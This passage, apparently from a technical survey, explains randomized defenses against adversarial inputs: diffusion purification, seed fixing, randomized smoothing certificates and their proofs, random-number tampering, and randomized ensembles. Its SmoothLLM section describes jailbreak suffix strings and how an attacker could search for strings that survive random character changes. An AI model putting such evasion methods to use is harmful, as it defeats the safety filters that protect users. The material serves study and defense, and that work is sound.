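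Fresh noise moves the cleaned picture much further than the attacker can, so the best change against one noise pattern is nearly useless against another. Liu and Wei measured how closely the best changes for two noise patterns lined up, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions, and found an average of 0.08. A change built by expectation over transformation scored only 0.17 against the best change for a particular noise pattern. They regard the gap as an obstacle to the attack and count protection as genuine only if it remains when the attacker knows the noise.

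Whether that is fair depends on whether some single change to a picture fools the defense under most noise patterns. For random resizing, such a change existed for practically every picture. Liu and colleagues doubt that one exists here. They let an attacker average over 128 known noise patterns, and the resulting change raised the classifier's error much less than a change aimed at one known pattern. But the attack took only one step and was tested on 128 pictures, so the search was very limited.

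A later experiment suggests that such changes are common, at least on larger pictures. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) built altered pictures against a simplified diffusion purifier with three denoising steps, averaging over five draws at each of 40 attack steps. They then tested the pictures on DiffPure, without having used its gradients or answers to build them. With changes of up to 4/255 on ImageNet-style pictures, 63.6% still fooled the system after it added noise and denoised them, compared with 6.0% for an ordinary attack on the classifier alone. However, the attacker knew the classifier behind the purifier, and the test left out pictures that any of the systems had misclassified before the attack.

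*NADD* (Nguyen, Ta and colleagues, 2026), another purification defense, starts from a much noisier picture and steers the result towards a random point a short distance from the submitted picture. The point has to be close enough to keep the content but far enough away not to restore the attacker's change. The steering also has to stop before the end, because when it ran all the way, the purifier rebuilt the attacker's change and robust accuracy fell to nearly zero.

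On CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 8/255, this defense kept 59.5% accuracy against a 200-step attack that averaged gradients, while adversarially trained networks of the same design kept 65% to 66%. Against AutoAttack, the defense kept a much higher 71.1%. The ImageNet record that Nguyen and colleagues report, 44.2% at 4/255, was also measured with AutoAttack, so it is probably too high. Their main experiments do not include an attacker who knows the noise, so it is unclear how much of the improvement depends on keeping the noise secret.

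Liu and colleagues tried to improve the cleaning and the randomness separately. Training the diffusion model on adversarial changes raised DiffPure's accuracy under their longer attack on CIFAR-10 from 48.9% to 55.8%. In the smaller model, the same training also helped against an attacker who knew the noise. An extra random stage in the denoising raised DiffPure's accuracy under the shorter attack from 56.0% to 59.8%, but lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures from 89.3% to 85.3%.

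A generative model can give some protection without randomness. *Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested compression programs that always give the same output for the same ImageNet picture. Some of these programs fill in plausible detail, such as the texture of leaves, when they rebuild the picture. Under attacks that changed the pictures by up to 4/255, accuracy was 34.5% when one program added realistic detail and 16.3% when it did not. Most of the attacks ran for only ten steps, so longer attacks may succeed more often.

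### Freezing the seed in three defenses

In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023), Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues drew a different conclusion about where DiffPure's protection comes from. They made a fixed version of three randomized defenses by resetting the random seed before every prediction, so that each defense always used the same noise. They then ran gradient attacks on the random and fixed versions, using CIFAR-10 images.

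One of the three was randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of a picture and takes a majority vote. The random and fixed versions had the same robust accuracy once the vote included about five copies, far fewer than the 100 in the original method. Lucas and colleagues concluded that the protection comes from combining the answers for several noisy copies, whether or not the noise changes between predictions.

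The second defense adds noise and then adjusts the picture towards what its network rates as typical of the training data. Its two versions behaved almost identically.

DiffPure was the exception. Its robust accuracy was 67% with one fixed noise pattern, 83% when it alternated between two, and 88% with fresh noise. With three patterns, it did as well as with fresh noise. Lucas and colleagues point out that the fixed version kept 76% of the random version's robust accuracy (67 out of 88), and credit most of the protection to the denoising.

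That conclusion looks weaker given the later tests, in which accuracy fell to roughly a third of its original level when the attacker knew the noise. The 88% is higher than the 70.6% that Nie and colleagues had reported, and it comes from a single component of AutoAttack, with no stated limit on the size of the changes. A weak attack makes both versions look good and hides the difference between them. Lucas and colleagues also describe the noise added at the start as DiffPure's only random part, although the original adds more during denoising. If that later noise kept varying, their fixed version was still partly random. In Liu and colleagues' test, the defense's accuracy fell by only two points when the attacker knew just the starting noise.

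The results for two and three patterns have another possible explanation. Suppose the attack worked against only one noise pattern, so that accuracy was 67% under that pattern and 100% under the others. With two patterns in rotation, overall accuracy would be (67 + 100)/2 = 83.5%. With three, it would be (67 + 100 + 100)/3 = 89%. The measured values were 83% and 88%. If so, the changing noise did protect DiffPure, but only from an attack that failed to find a single change that worked on several patterns.

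Lucas and colleagues argue more convincingly that a fixed seed makes a defense easier to check. When the same picture always gets the same answer, an evaluator can search a small region around it point by point and compare the result with a gradient attack. They tried this on a non-random defense already well known for obstructing gradients. Of the pictures for which any of their methods found an adversarial example, one run of the gradient attack succeeded on 63% and the point-by-point search on 95%. On an undefended network, the figures were 92% and 98%. A large gap is evidence that the gradient attack is missing adversarial examples.

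### The cost of repeated tries

Fresh noise has a disadvantage that does not depend on gradients, because each new try with the same picture gives the defense another chance to fail. If a defense makes a fresh, independent draw each time and classifies a particular altered picture correctly with probability p, the probability that it is right N times in a row is p^N. If p is 0.99, this is about 0.90 after 10 tries and 0.37 after 100. If p is 0.999, it falls to about 0.37 after 1,000 tries.

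With a fixed seed, the answer for that picture is either always right or always wrong. If the defender picks the seed at random once, the probability that the answer is right is still p, however often the attacker resubmits the picture. Lucas and colleagues call the difference the "nag factor", after children who keep asking until a parent gives in. To exploit it, the attacker only needs to see the returned label and can resubmit the same picture without knowing anything about the defense.

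The formula applies to each picture separately, so putting a defense's overall accuracy into it can exaggerate the damage from repeated tries. Suppose a defense is right on 99% of altered pictures in a single try. If it has a 99% chance of being right on every picture, only 37% will survive 100 tries. If it is always right on 99 pictures out of 100 and always wrong on the other, 99% will survive any number of tries. Real defenses fall between these two cases, and repeated tries expose the pictures near a decision boundary.

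Voting helps with most pictures, but not with those whose noisy copies are only slightly more likely to be classified right than wrong. Suppose the defender votes over 101 noisy copies and there are only two classes. If each copy is right with probability 0.75, the vote is wrong less than once in a million times. At 0.6, the vote is right about 98% of the time, but the chance that it is right 100 times in a row is only about one in eight. Lucas and colleagues measured the effect by classifying 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test picture and grouping them into votes. Randomized smoothing did worse than its fixed version under repeated tries at every group size, including the standard 100.

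All this matters when retries are cheap and one success is enough. Someone trying to post a banned picture may be able to upload it again and again until a filter lets it through. The calculation changes if a failed attempt can get the attacker caught. Suppose that happens with probability c after each failure. Each try then ends in success with probability 1 − p, in capture with probability pc, or in another try. The chance of succeeding before being caught is

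(1 − p) / (1 − p + pc).

With p = 0.99, the attacker eventually succeeds for certain if c is zero, about half the time if c is 1%, and about 9% of the time if c is 10%.

A fixed seed does not fully stop a persistent attacker either. Sending the identical picture twice no longer helps, but the attacker can alter the picture slightly and try again. These tries are not independent, so p^N no longer describes them, and each one takes the attacker some work.

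### Query-only attacks and leaked seeds

Fresh noise has a clearer advantage against attackers who have no copy of the model and can only submit pictures and read the answers. Lucas and colleagues accept this, citing a 2019 benchmark by Dong and colleagues. Such an attacker often makes a small change to a picture and checks whether the score for the correct class goes down. Fresh noise makes this comparison less reliable because the score changes even when the picture does not.

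The attacker can average out the noise, and the number of queries this takes follows the same square law as in a timing attack. If the small change lowers the score by d and the noise has standard deviation σ, the attacker must query each of the two pictures 2(σ/d)² times to bring the typical error of the comparison down to d. If the noise is ten times as large as the effect, one rough comparison takes 200 queries per picture, and an attack may need thousands of comparisons. With a fixed seed, one query per picture can be enough.

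The benefit therefore depends on how many queries the defender allows. Fresh noise does nothing against the attack by Wang and colleagues, who prepared their pictures on another system and sent no test queries to the target. It also hinders honest evaluators, who use query-only attacks to check whether a defense merely obstructs gradients. Lucas and colleagues suggest running those attacks on a fixed-seed copy. If the attacks work much better there, the randomness may be hiding a weakness.

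A fixed seed also has to stay secret for as long as the defender uses it. Anyone who learns the seed, or the starting state of the random number generator, can tailor an attack to the exact noise the defense will use. The smaller version of DiffPure fell to 16.8% in this situation, which Liu and colleagues consider realistic.

Smoothing held up better in practice. Lucas and colleagues found that, with at least five noisy copies in the vote, attackers who knew the fixed noise did about as well as those who faced fresh noise. But smoothing's mathematical guarantee assumes random noise, so it no longer holds if an attacker can fit the picture to one known set of noise patterns.

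## Gaussian smoothing and its certificate

The accuracy figures for DiffPure and similar defenses are upper bounds, while randomized smoothing provides a lower bound. It takes a vote over many noisy copies of a picture and comes with a certificate, a proof that no change below a certain size can alter the outcome.

### The smoothed classifier

The method starts from any ordinary classifier f, called the base classifier. Gaussian noise means that a computer adds an independent, normally distributed random number, with mean zero and standard deviation σ, to every number in the picture x. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f would return most often over all possible draws of the noise:

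g(x) = the class c with the largest probability P(f(x + η) = c), where η is the noise.

If f labels 80% of the noisy copies of a picture "cat" and 15% "fox", then g returns "cat". An attacker may find a tiny change that makes f label the picture itself "truck", but this has little effect on g. The distribution of noisy copies of the altered picture overlaps with that of the original, and f gives a noisy copy the same label whichever picture it came from. The vote can therefore change only gradually as the picture changes.

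Although g is defined using probabilities, it always gives the same answer for the same picture. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) makes the same point about a version of smoothing that protects against tampered training data. Randomness comes in only because the defender can't run f on every possible noisy copy and has to estimate the vote from a sample.

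### From differential privacy to an exact radius

The first certificate of this kind for networks large enough to handle ImageNet came from Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*. Differential privacy is a way of releasing statistics about a database without revealing much about any one record. A randomized calculation M has this property, with parameters ε and δ, if for any two databases D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible results,

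P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) is in S) + δ.

Lecuyer and colleagues treated the picture as the database and its pixels as the records. They added noise inside the network so that the inequality held for any two pictures within a chosen distance of each other. The network's scores lie between 0 and 1, and the average score of each class over the noise then obeys the same inequality. Let p_A be the average score of the top class and p_B that of the runner-up. An attack within the chosen distance can lower the first to no less than (p_A − δ)/e^ε and raise the second to no more than e^ε · p_B + δ. The top class therefore stays on top if

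p_A > e^(2ε) · p_B + (1 + e^ε)δ.

This is a valid guarantee, but it greatly understates how robust the smoothed classifier is. Suppose σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01. With the standard rule for matching Gaussian noise to ε and δ, the argument covers changes with an ℓ2 size of up to about 0.28. Li and colleagues soon improved on this using information theory. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, then found the largest radius that anyone can prove from these quantities:

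R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Here p_A is the probability that f returns the top class for a noisy copy of x, and p_B is the same probability for the runner-up. Φ(z) is the probability that a normally distributed number with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) ≈ 2.33. By the theorem, g gives the same answer for every picture whose ℓ2 distance from x is less than R.

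In the example, Φ⁻¹(0.01) ≈ −2.33, so R ≈ 0.25 × (2.33 + 2.33) ≈ 1.16, about four times the radius from differential privacy. For scale, a change of ℓ2 size 1 could move 100 pixel values by about 25 levels each on the 0–255 scale, or 1,000 values by about 8 levels each.

If the defender knows only p_A, the worst case is that all the other votes go to one class, so p_B = 1 − p_A and the formula simplifies to R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). With σ = 0.5, the radius is 0.13 for p_A = 0.6, 0.64 for p_A = 0.9 and 1.55 for p_A = 0.999. The formula gives no guarantee when p_A is ½ or less.

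The theorem assumes nothing about how f works, so it applies to networks of any size. More noise increases the radius only if f can still classify the noisier pictures correctly. An ordinary network usually cannot, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on pictures with the same level of noise.

### The Neyman–Pearson argument

Suppose there are two classes, A and B, and the defender knows only that the base classifier f returns A for a share p_A of the noisy copies of a picture x. The attacker adds a change v to the picture. Among all base classifiers consistent with p_A, the proof finds the one that the attack would damage most, which is the one that returns A for the smallest share of the noisy copies of x + v.

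A base classifier amounts to a division of all possible pictures between A and B. To make A's new share as small as possible, A should get the pictures that are common among noisy copies of x but rare among noisy copies of x + v. For a picture z, the ratio of the second density to the first is

exp( v·(z − x)/σ² − ‖v‖²/(2σ²) ),

where ‖v‖ is the ℓ2 size of the change. The worst classifier gives A the pictures with the lowest ratios, in order, until they add up to p_A. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result from 1933 about the best way to tell two distributions apart, proves that no other division does worse. Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, describe the same choice as a knapsack problem, in which each picture uses up part of a fixed budget p_A and adds something to a total that should stay small.

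The ratio depends on z only through v·(z − x), which measures how far z lies from x in the direction of the attack. Class A therefore gets everything on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to v. Along that direction, the noise is a single normal number with standard deviation σ, so the boundary has to lie at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from x. Moving the picture towards it by ‖v‖ leaves A with a share of

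Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖v‖/σ).

This is more than ½ exactly when ‖v‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p_A). That condition is the two-class form of the theorem. In the example with σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.99, the boundary is 1.16 away. An attack of size 1 leaves A with at least 63% of the votes, and one of size 1.16 can reduce that share to 50%.

A classifier with this flat boundary has the stated p_A, so nobody can prove a larger radius without knowing more about f. Real networks have more complicated boundaries and often resist somewhat larger changes. Cohen and colleagues attacked a smoothed ImageNet classifier and found adversarial examples for 17% of the images when changes could be up to 1.5 times the certified radius, and for 53% at up to twice the radius.

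### Sampling, the confidence bound and abstention

To issue a certificate, the defender has to estimate p_A from random noisy copies. Cohen and colleagues do this as follows.

1. They run f on a small batch of noisy copies, usually 100, and take the most common class as A.
2. They run f on a new batch of 100,000 copies and count how often it returns A.
3. From the count, they calculate a lower bound on p_A that has at most a 0.1% chance of being too high.
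4. If the bound is above ½, they report A with the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise the procedure abstains.

The second batch has to be new because a class that wins the first batch may have won partly by luck, and reusing those votes would tend to make the estimate of p_A too high.

The third step usually uses the Clopper–Pearson bound, which rules out any p_A so low that a count at least as high as the observed one would occur no more than 0.1% of the time. If A gets 99,000 of 100,000 votes, the bound is about 0.989, and with σ = 0.5 the radius is just under 1.15, compared with 1.16 if p_A were taken to be the raw vote share of 0.99. If A gets 99 of 100 votes, the bound is 0.911 and the radius falls to 0.67.

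If f returns A with probability p, it does so n times in a row with probability pⁿ. Even after n unanimous votes, the defender can therefore rule out only values of p below 0.001^(1/n) at 99.9% confidence, whatever the true value is.

| Unanimous votes | Lower bound on p_A (99.9% confidence) | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.50σ |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ |
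| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.81σ |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999931 | 4.35σ |

A base classifier that returned A for every picture would have an infinite true radius, but 100,000 samples would still certify only about 3.8σ. Certifying 4σ takes about 218,000 unanimous votes, and 5σ takes about 24 million. Published results often show certified accuracy declining gradually as the radius grows and then dropping sharply. Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, attributes this pattern to the limit that the number of samples puts on the certified radius.

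Voráček also objects to fixing the number of samples in advance. Ten votes out of 100,000 may be enough to show that a picture will not reach the required radius, and the rest are then wasted. In a close case, the defender can't add more samples after the first 100,000, because the 0.1% allowance for error is already used up. Voráček instead uses a confidence sequence, a series of bounds that are all valid at once with the required probability. The defender can then check after every vote and stop as soon as the answer is clear.

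The 0.1% chance of error applies to each certificate separately, so an attacker who can resubmit a picture gets another chance at a wrong certificate each time. Lowering that chance to one in a million shrinks the certified radius only slightly, and 100,000 unanimous votes still certify a radius of 3.64σ.

Classifying a picture without certifying it takes far fewer samples. With 100 noisy copies, a prediction on ImageNet took Cohen and colleagues 0.15 seconds, compared with 110 seconds for a certificate. The system abstains if the leading class is not clearly ahead. On ordinary ImageNet pictures, it abstained 12% of the time with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. An attacker can make it abstain much more often by bringing the vote close to a tie, even with a change smaller than the certified radius. Within that radius, the certificate guarantees that the winning class stays the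 same, but a small sample may not be enough to identify it.

### Certificates without secrecy or randomness

Expectation over transformation defeats random resizing by attacking the network's average behavior. Smoothing uses the network's average behavior under Gaussian noise as the classifier, and the theorem limits how much a small change to the input can shift that average. An attacker who averages out the noise therefore still can't change the prediction within the certified radius.

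*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) assumes a white-box attacker, who knows everything about the defense except the noise the defender will draw next. The defender draws new noise for every query, so no seed has to stay secret permanently. But the noise must stay hidden until the attacker has chosen a picture, because the confidence bound assumes that the picture and the noise are independent.

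Some versions of smoothing remove even this requirement. Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for L_1 Certified Robustness*, designed one for attacks with a limited ℓ1 size, the sum of the absolute changes to all the pixel values. In the simplest version, the defender picks a threshold s for each pixel value uniformly at random between 0 and 2λ, a chosen number of at least 1. If s falls between 0 and 1, it splits the range of possible values into two intervals, and the defender replaces the pixel value with the midpoint of its interval. If s is above 1, the defender replaces the value with ½, which erases it.

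Suppose an attacker changes one pixel value from 0.40 to 0.45. The replacement differs only if the threshold lands between those two numbers, which happens with probability 0.05/(2λ). The probability that the base classifier receives a different picture is at most the sum of these probabilities over all pixels, ‖v‖₁/(2λ), where ‖v‖₁ is the ℓ1 size of the attack. No class's share of the votes can change by more than that. If the top class leads the runner-up by a margin m, it therefore stays ahead under every attack with ℓ1 size smaller than λm.

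This argument works even if the thresholds for different pixels depend on one another, so a single random number can set all of them. Ordinary image files store each value as one of 256 levels, which leaves only 255 × 2λ distinct cases, or 510 when 2λ = 2. The defender can run the base classifier on all of them and count the votes exactly. If one class won 459 votes and the runner-up won the other 51, the margin would be 0.8 and the certified ℓ1 radius would also be 0.8.

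The result involves no random draw, so it needs no confidence bound and sampling cannot produce a false certificate. Levine and Feizi report that the method also certified substantially larger ℓ1 radii than earlier methods on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. It requires inputs with a limited range and a fixed set of levels. Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Fractional Lp Threat Models*, extended the method to other ways of measuring a change, with the same restriction. For ℓ2 attacks, Levine and Feizi (2021) describe a deterministic method by Kao and colleagues, but its computation grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so it is practical only after other techniques have reduced the picture to a few numbers. For ℓ2 certificates on full-size pictures, the vote is too large to count, so sampling is still the usual way to estimate it.

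### Certified accuracy since 2019

Certified accuracy is the share of test pictures that are classified correctly with a certified radius of at least a given size. Unlike accuracy measured under a particular attack, it is a lower bound on accuracy under any attack within that radius. Cohen and colleagues obtained these results on 500 ImageNet pictures, choosing the best noise level for each radius.

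| ℓ2 radius | Accuracy without an attack | Certified accuracy | Noise level σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
| 1 | 57% | 37% | 0.5 |
| 2 | 57% | 19% | 0.5 |
| 3 | 44% | 12% | 1 |

No other certified defense worked on full-size ImageNet pictures at the time. The table also shows that the noise needed for larger radii lowers the classifier's accuracy on pictures that nobody has attacked.

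The largest later gain came from denoising. Because the theorem allows any base classifier, f can be a diffusion model that denoises the image followed by an ordinary classifier that labels it. DiffPure works in much the same way, but here the defender also takes a vote and gets a certificate. In 2022 a team led by Nicholas Carlini used this approach to raise certified accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5 from 49% in 2019 to 71%, without training any new networks.

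More recent work tries to fix the errors that denoising introduces. At high noise levels, the diffusion model misjudges the noise and produces pictures unlike those the classifier learned from. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) describes a way to train the classifier to handle these errors. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, this raised certified accuracy at a radius of 1.25 from 89.8% to 92.0%. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) reports ImageNet tests at noise levels of 1.0 to 2.0, using a classifier that labels 88.6% of unaltered pictures correctly. Voting over five denoised versions of each noisy copy, instead of using one, increased certified accuracy but reduced accuracy on unaltered pictures.

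Smoothing still compares well with certificates that use no sampling. Zargarbashi and colleagues certified 56.1% accuracy on ImageNet at the small radius of 0.14, using 2,000 runs of an older type of network and a 5% allowance for error. They cite 35.0% for a method that proves robustness from the network's internal structure in a single run, although that method used a different network.

### Small changes and large pictures

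A certified ℓ2 radius of 0.5 covers only very small changes to an image. It doesn't cover cropping the picture, rotating it or putting a sticker on it, unless the resulting change in pixel values has an ℓ2 norm below 0.5. An attacker can also use the certificate to narrow the search for adversarial examples. Cullen and colleagues searched only outside the certified radius and found adversarial examples more successfully than earlier attacks on smoothed classifiers.

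The guarantee is especially weak against faint changes to every pixel. If a picture contains d numbers and an attacker changes each by up to e, the ℓ2 size of the total change can reach e√d. A certified ℓ2 radius of R therefore guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only R/√d, as *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) notes. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers, so √d is about 388. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 then covers changes of up to about 0.0013 to every value. That is about a third of one level on the 0 to 255 scale, which is too small a change for an 8-bit image file to store.

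The ImageNet attacks on DiffPure changed each value by up to 4 levels, which is an ℓ2 size of up to 6.1 on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. Even if every vote agreed, certifying that radius with 100,000 samples would require a σ of at least 1.6, which is enough noise to obscure most of the picture.

A different kind of noise would not solve the problem. *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) proves that any noise able to guarantee a fixed ℓ∞ radius for every base classifier must have a variance that grows in proportion to d in at least 99% of the pixels. In large enough images, this noise hides the content. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) proves a similar result for noise drawn independently for each pixel, and shows that Gaussian noise is about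 as good as any other noise of that type. These results apply to certificates that treat the base classifier as a black box, so guarantees that use information about the network could still be stronger.

Papers differ on whether large pictures also weaken ℓ2 certificates. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) cites an upper limit on the ℓ2 radius that contains a factor of 1/√d. But the limit also contains the typical length of the noise, which grows in proportion to √d for Gaussian noise with a fixed σ. The two factors cancel, leaving a limit of roughly 5σ at any size. Cohen and colleagues expected larger pictures to help, because a picture of 224 by 224 pixels stays recognizable under noise that ruins a 56 by 56 version, so the defender can use a higher σ.

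### The cost of certification

At 110 seconds per picture, certification is too slow for most live systems. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) report in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* that it usually takes 10,000 to 100,000 runs of the network for each input. Their method runs the network once, estimates how noise would affect its output, and draws the samples from that estimate. On small devices such as the Raspberry Pi 4, it was up to 494 times as fast as ordinary smoothing.

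The faster estimate is somewhat less certain because it treats the network as approximately linear near the picture. The confidence bound covers only the error from sampling the approximate distribution, so taking more samples will not reveal whether the approximation overstates p_A.

Zargarbashi and colleagues give up a different part of the guarantee, replacing the certificate with a quick test that accepts or rejects a prediction after one additional run of the network. The test is tuned on a set of typical pictures. The vote itself took 50 runs, so the total was 51 instead of 2,000. The quick test accepted 56% of predictions at a radius of 0.14, compared with 70% for full smoothing. They guarantee that, on average over future pictures, the test will accept no more than 5% whose class an attack has changed. This average gives little protection when the attacker chooses which pictures to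 submit, because the failures may be concentrated in one class or type of picture.

### Certificates made false by bad noise

A certificate can also be false because the defender did not use the noise that the theorem assumes. Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023), in *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, tested an attacker who could tamper only with the computer's random number generator, for example by compromising a cloud service or a software library. They altered the generator in NumPy, a widely used Python math library, and used the altered generator to certify 500 CIFAR-10 pictures.

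The software uses 64 random bits to make each normally distributed number, and one of those bits sets the number's sign. The most effective attack turned negative numbers into positive ones. In its strongest form it left no negative noise, so every noisy copy was brighter than the original. Sampling these copies did not detect a class boundary among darker pictures, however close it was. The certified radius of one picture grew to 81 times its proper size, and 28% of pictures got a radius at least 1.5 times too large.

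A milder form changed only some of the signs. The largest error was a factor of 18, and 9% of pictures got a radius at least 1.5 times too large. The classifier's accuracy hardly changed, so the defender would have had no obvious reason to suspect tampering. NIST's standard tests for random number generators detected the tampering in streams of a million bits. For three of the tests, NIST sets a minimum of only 100 bits, but the tampering became clear only above 100,000 bits. A different attack, which moved some of the noise closer to zero, also passed a common statistical test for a normal distribution.

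The usual standards for random numbers come from cryptography, where the main requirement is that nobody can predict the next number, but smoothing depends much more on the shape of the distribution. Dahiya and colleagues recommend testing that shape directly, using about 100,000 samples and several tests, since none of the tests they tried caught every attack. They warn that continuous testing would be too slow for many systems.

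Defenders can also distort the noise by accident. Some systems discard noisy copies on which the base classifier is unsure and count only the remaining votes. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) shows that putting the winning class's share of those votes into the usual formula can produce a false certificate. Suppose a system discards nine copies out of ten and class A wins 90% of the rest. Only 9% of all the noisy copies were both kept and labelled A, and the theorem applies to that 9%. The usual formula does not account for the fact that the share of copies kept may change when the attacker alters the picture.

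In one of their examples, the usual formula gives a radius of 0.19, although the label changes at a distance of 0.10. They also found label changes inside the supposedly safe radius of a published filter. The general remedy is to count the discarded copies in the total. This needs no extra runs of the network, but it usually gives a smaller radius.

### SmoothLLM and fragile attack strings

For text, which has no direct equivalent of a faint change to every pixel, smoothing can use noise that randomly replaces words or characters. The size of an attack is then the number of words or characters it changes. The Neyman–Pearson argument still applies, although the formulas are less tidy. Delattre and colleagues extended it to safety filters that judge text and a picture together. They proved that separate certificates for the text and the picture do not combine into a certificate for the pair,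 because text and a picture that are each harmless alone may be harmful together.

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) used random changes to defend chatbots against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to produce content it would normally refuse. Some jailbreaks attach a string of odd-looking characters, found by an automated search, to a harmful request. Robey and colleagues found that randomly changing 10% of the characters in these strings could reduce the success rate to below 1%.

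SmoothLLM makes several copies of the prompt, randomly changes a set percentage of the characters in each, and gets the chatbot's response to every copy. A separate check labels each response as harmful or harmless, and the system returns a randomly chosen response from the majority group. In tests on four types of jailbreak, SmoothLLM greatly reduced the success rate, but it made ordinary answers somewhat worse and required running the chatbot once for each copy.

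Robey and colleagues' guarantee for SmoothLLM assumes that there is some number k such that the jailbreak always fails once k or more characters of the attack string have changed. Given k, one can calculate the probability that the defense succeeds. If a 240-character prompt contains a 100-character attack string and the defense changes 24 characters at random, then on average 10 of the changes fall in the attack string, and the probability of at least 8 is about 86%. If k is 8, each altered copy of the prompt therefore has at least an 86% chance of defeating the jailbreak. With ten copies, the probability that at least half of them do so is about 99.9%.

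The assumption has not held up in its strict form. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested it on two open models with 7 billion parameters each, which is small by current standards. As they changed more characters, the attacks' success rate declined gradually instead of dropping to zero, and the curves they fitted levelled off at a few percent or less. Jailbreaks written in ordinary language were harder to disrupt than strings of odd characters, as one might expect, since language models, like people, can read text with typos.

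Kumarappan and Mehrotra therefore replaced the assumption with a weaker one, that a jailbreak still succeeds with probability at most ε after k or more changes. In the example with ten copies, setting ε to 5% lowers each copy's chance of defeating the jailbreak from 86% to 82%, and the vote still succeeds about 99.6% of the time. The value of ε makes little difference as long as it is small for the given attack.

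Measurements on existing attacks cannot establish that. An average success rate of 5% could mean that every attack string works on 5% of the altered copies, in which case the vote stops nearly every attack. It could also mean that 5% of the strings work on every copy, and voting does nothing against those. An attacker who knows about the defense can search for such strings by testing candidates on many randomly altered copies and keeping those that succeed most often, much as expectation over transformation does with images. Robey and colleagues found that SmoothLLM resisted one attack adapted in a similar way, but that result is evidence only about that attack. Cohen and colleagues' theorem covers every attack within the radius because it makes no assumption about how the attacker chose the change.

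## A random choice among several classifiers

Smoothing has to run a network on many noisy copies of each picture. Keeping several different classifiers and picking one at random for each picture takes less computation. The random choice has only a handful of possible outcomes, so theorists can work out exactly when it helps.

### A coin flip between two classifiers

Suppose two classifiers both label a photograph "cat". An attacker can make the first one fail by brightening the picture slightly and the second one by darkening it slightly, but no permitted change makes both fail. If the attacker knows which classifier the defender uses, either one alone has 0% accuracy on this picture under attack. If the defender flips a fair coin to choose between them after the attacker has submitted the picture, accuracy is 50%, as in matching pennies. As with other random draws, the protection disappears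 if the attacker sees the result first or can keep trying.

Most sets of pictures also include some that fool only one of the classifiers, or both at once. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, worked out when the coin flip still pays. Let r be the share of inputs on which an attacker can fool either classifier, but not both with the same change. Let b be the share on which one change fools both, a the share on which the attacker can fool only the first, and c the share on which it can fool only the second. Used alone, the classifiers have error rates under attack of e₁ = r + b + a and e₂ = r + b + c. With a fair coin flip, the error rate is

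r/2 + b + a/2 + c/2 = ½(e₁ + e₂ − r).

The coin flip's error rate is lower than both e₁ and e₂ exactly when r is larger than the difference between them. If the classifiers fail on 50% and 60% of inputs and r is 20%, the coin flip lowers the error rate to 45%. If r is only 5%, the coin flip gives 52.5%, so the defender should always use the first classifier.

Choosing between two classifiers with a biased coin never beats the best of three simpler options, which are using the first alone, using the second alone, and tossing a fair coin. On the inputs in r, the attacker targets whichever classifier is more likely to be chosen, so the error rate plotted against the odds consists of two straight lines that meet at 50–50. The lowest error rate is therefore either at 50–50 or at one of the ends, where only one classifier is used. With three classifiers, the best odds always come from a short fixed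 list, which includes (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) and (1/2, 1/4, 1/4).

More classifiers allow a larger gain. If M classifiers each have an error rate of e under attack, no mixture of them can have an error rate below e/M. *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues, 2023) gives an extreme example with infinitely many classifiers. The only input is the center of a circle, and the attacker can move it anywhere within the circle. Each classifier has a straight boundary that touches the circle at one point, and it fails only there. An attacker who knows the boundary moves the input to that point, so each classifier on its own has 0% accuracy. If the defender draws the direction of the boundary at random, the attacker has practically no chance of picking the right point, and accuracy is 100%. But a single classifier that ignored the input and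 always returned the correct label would also have 100% accuracy here, without any randomness.

### Mixtures and the best deterministic classifier

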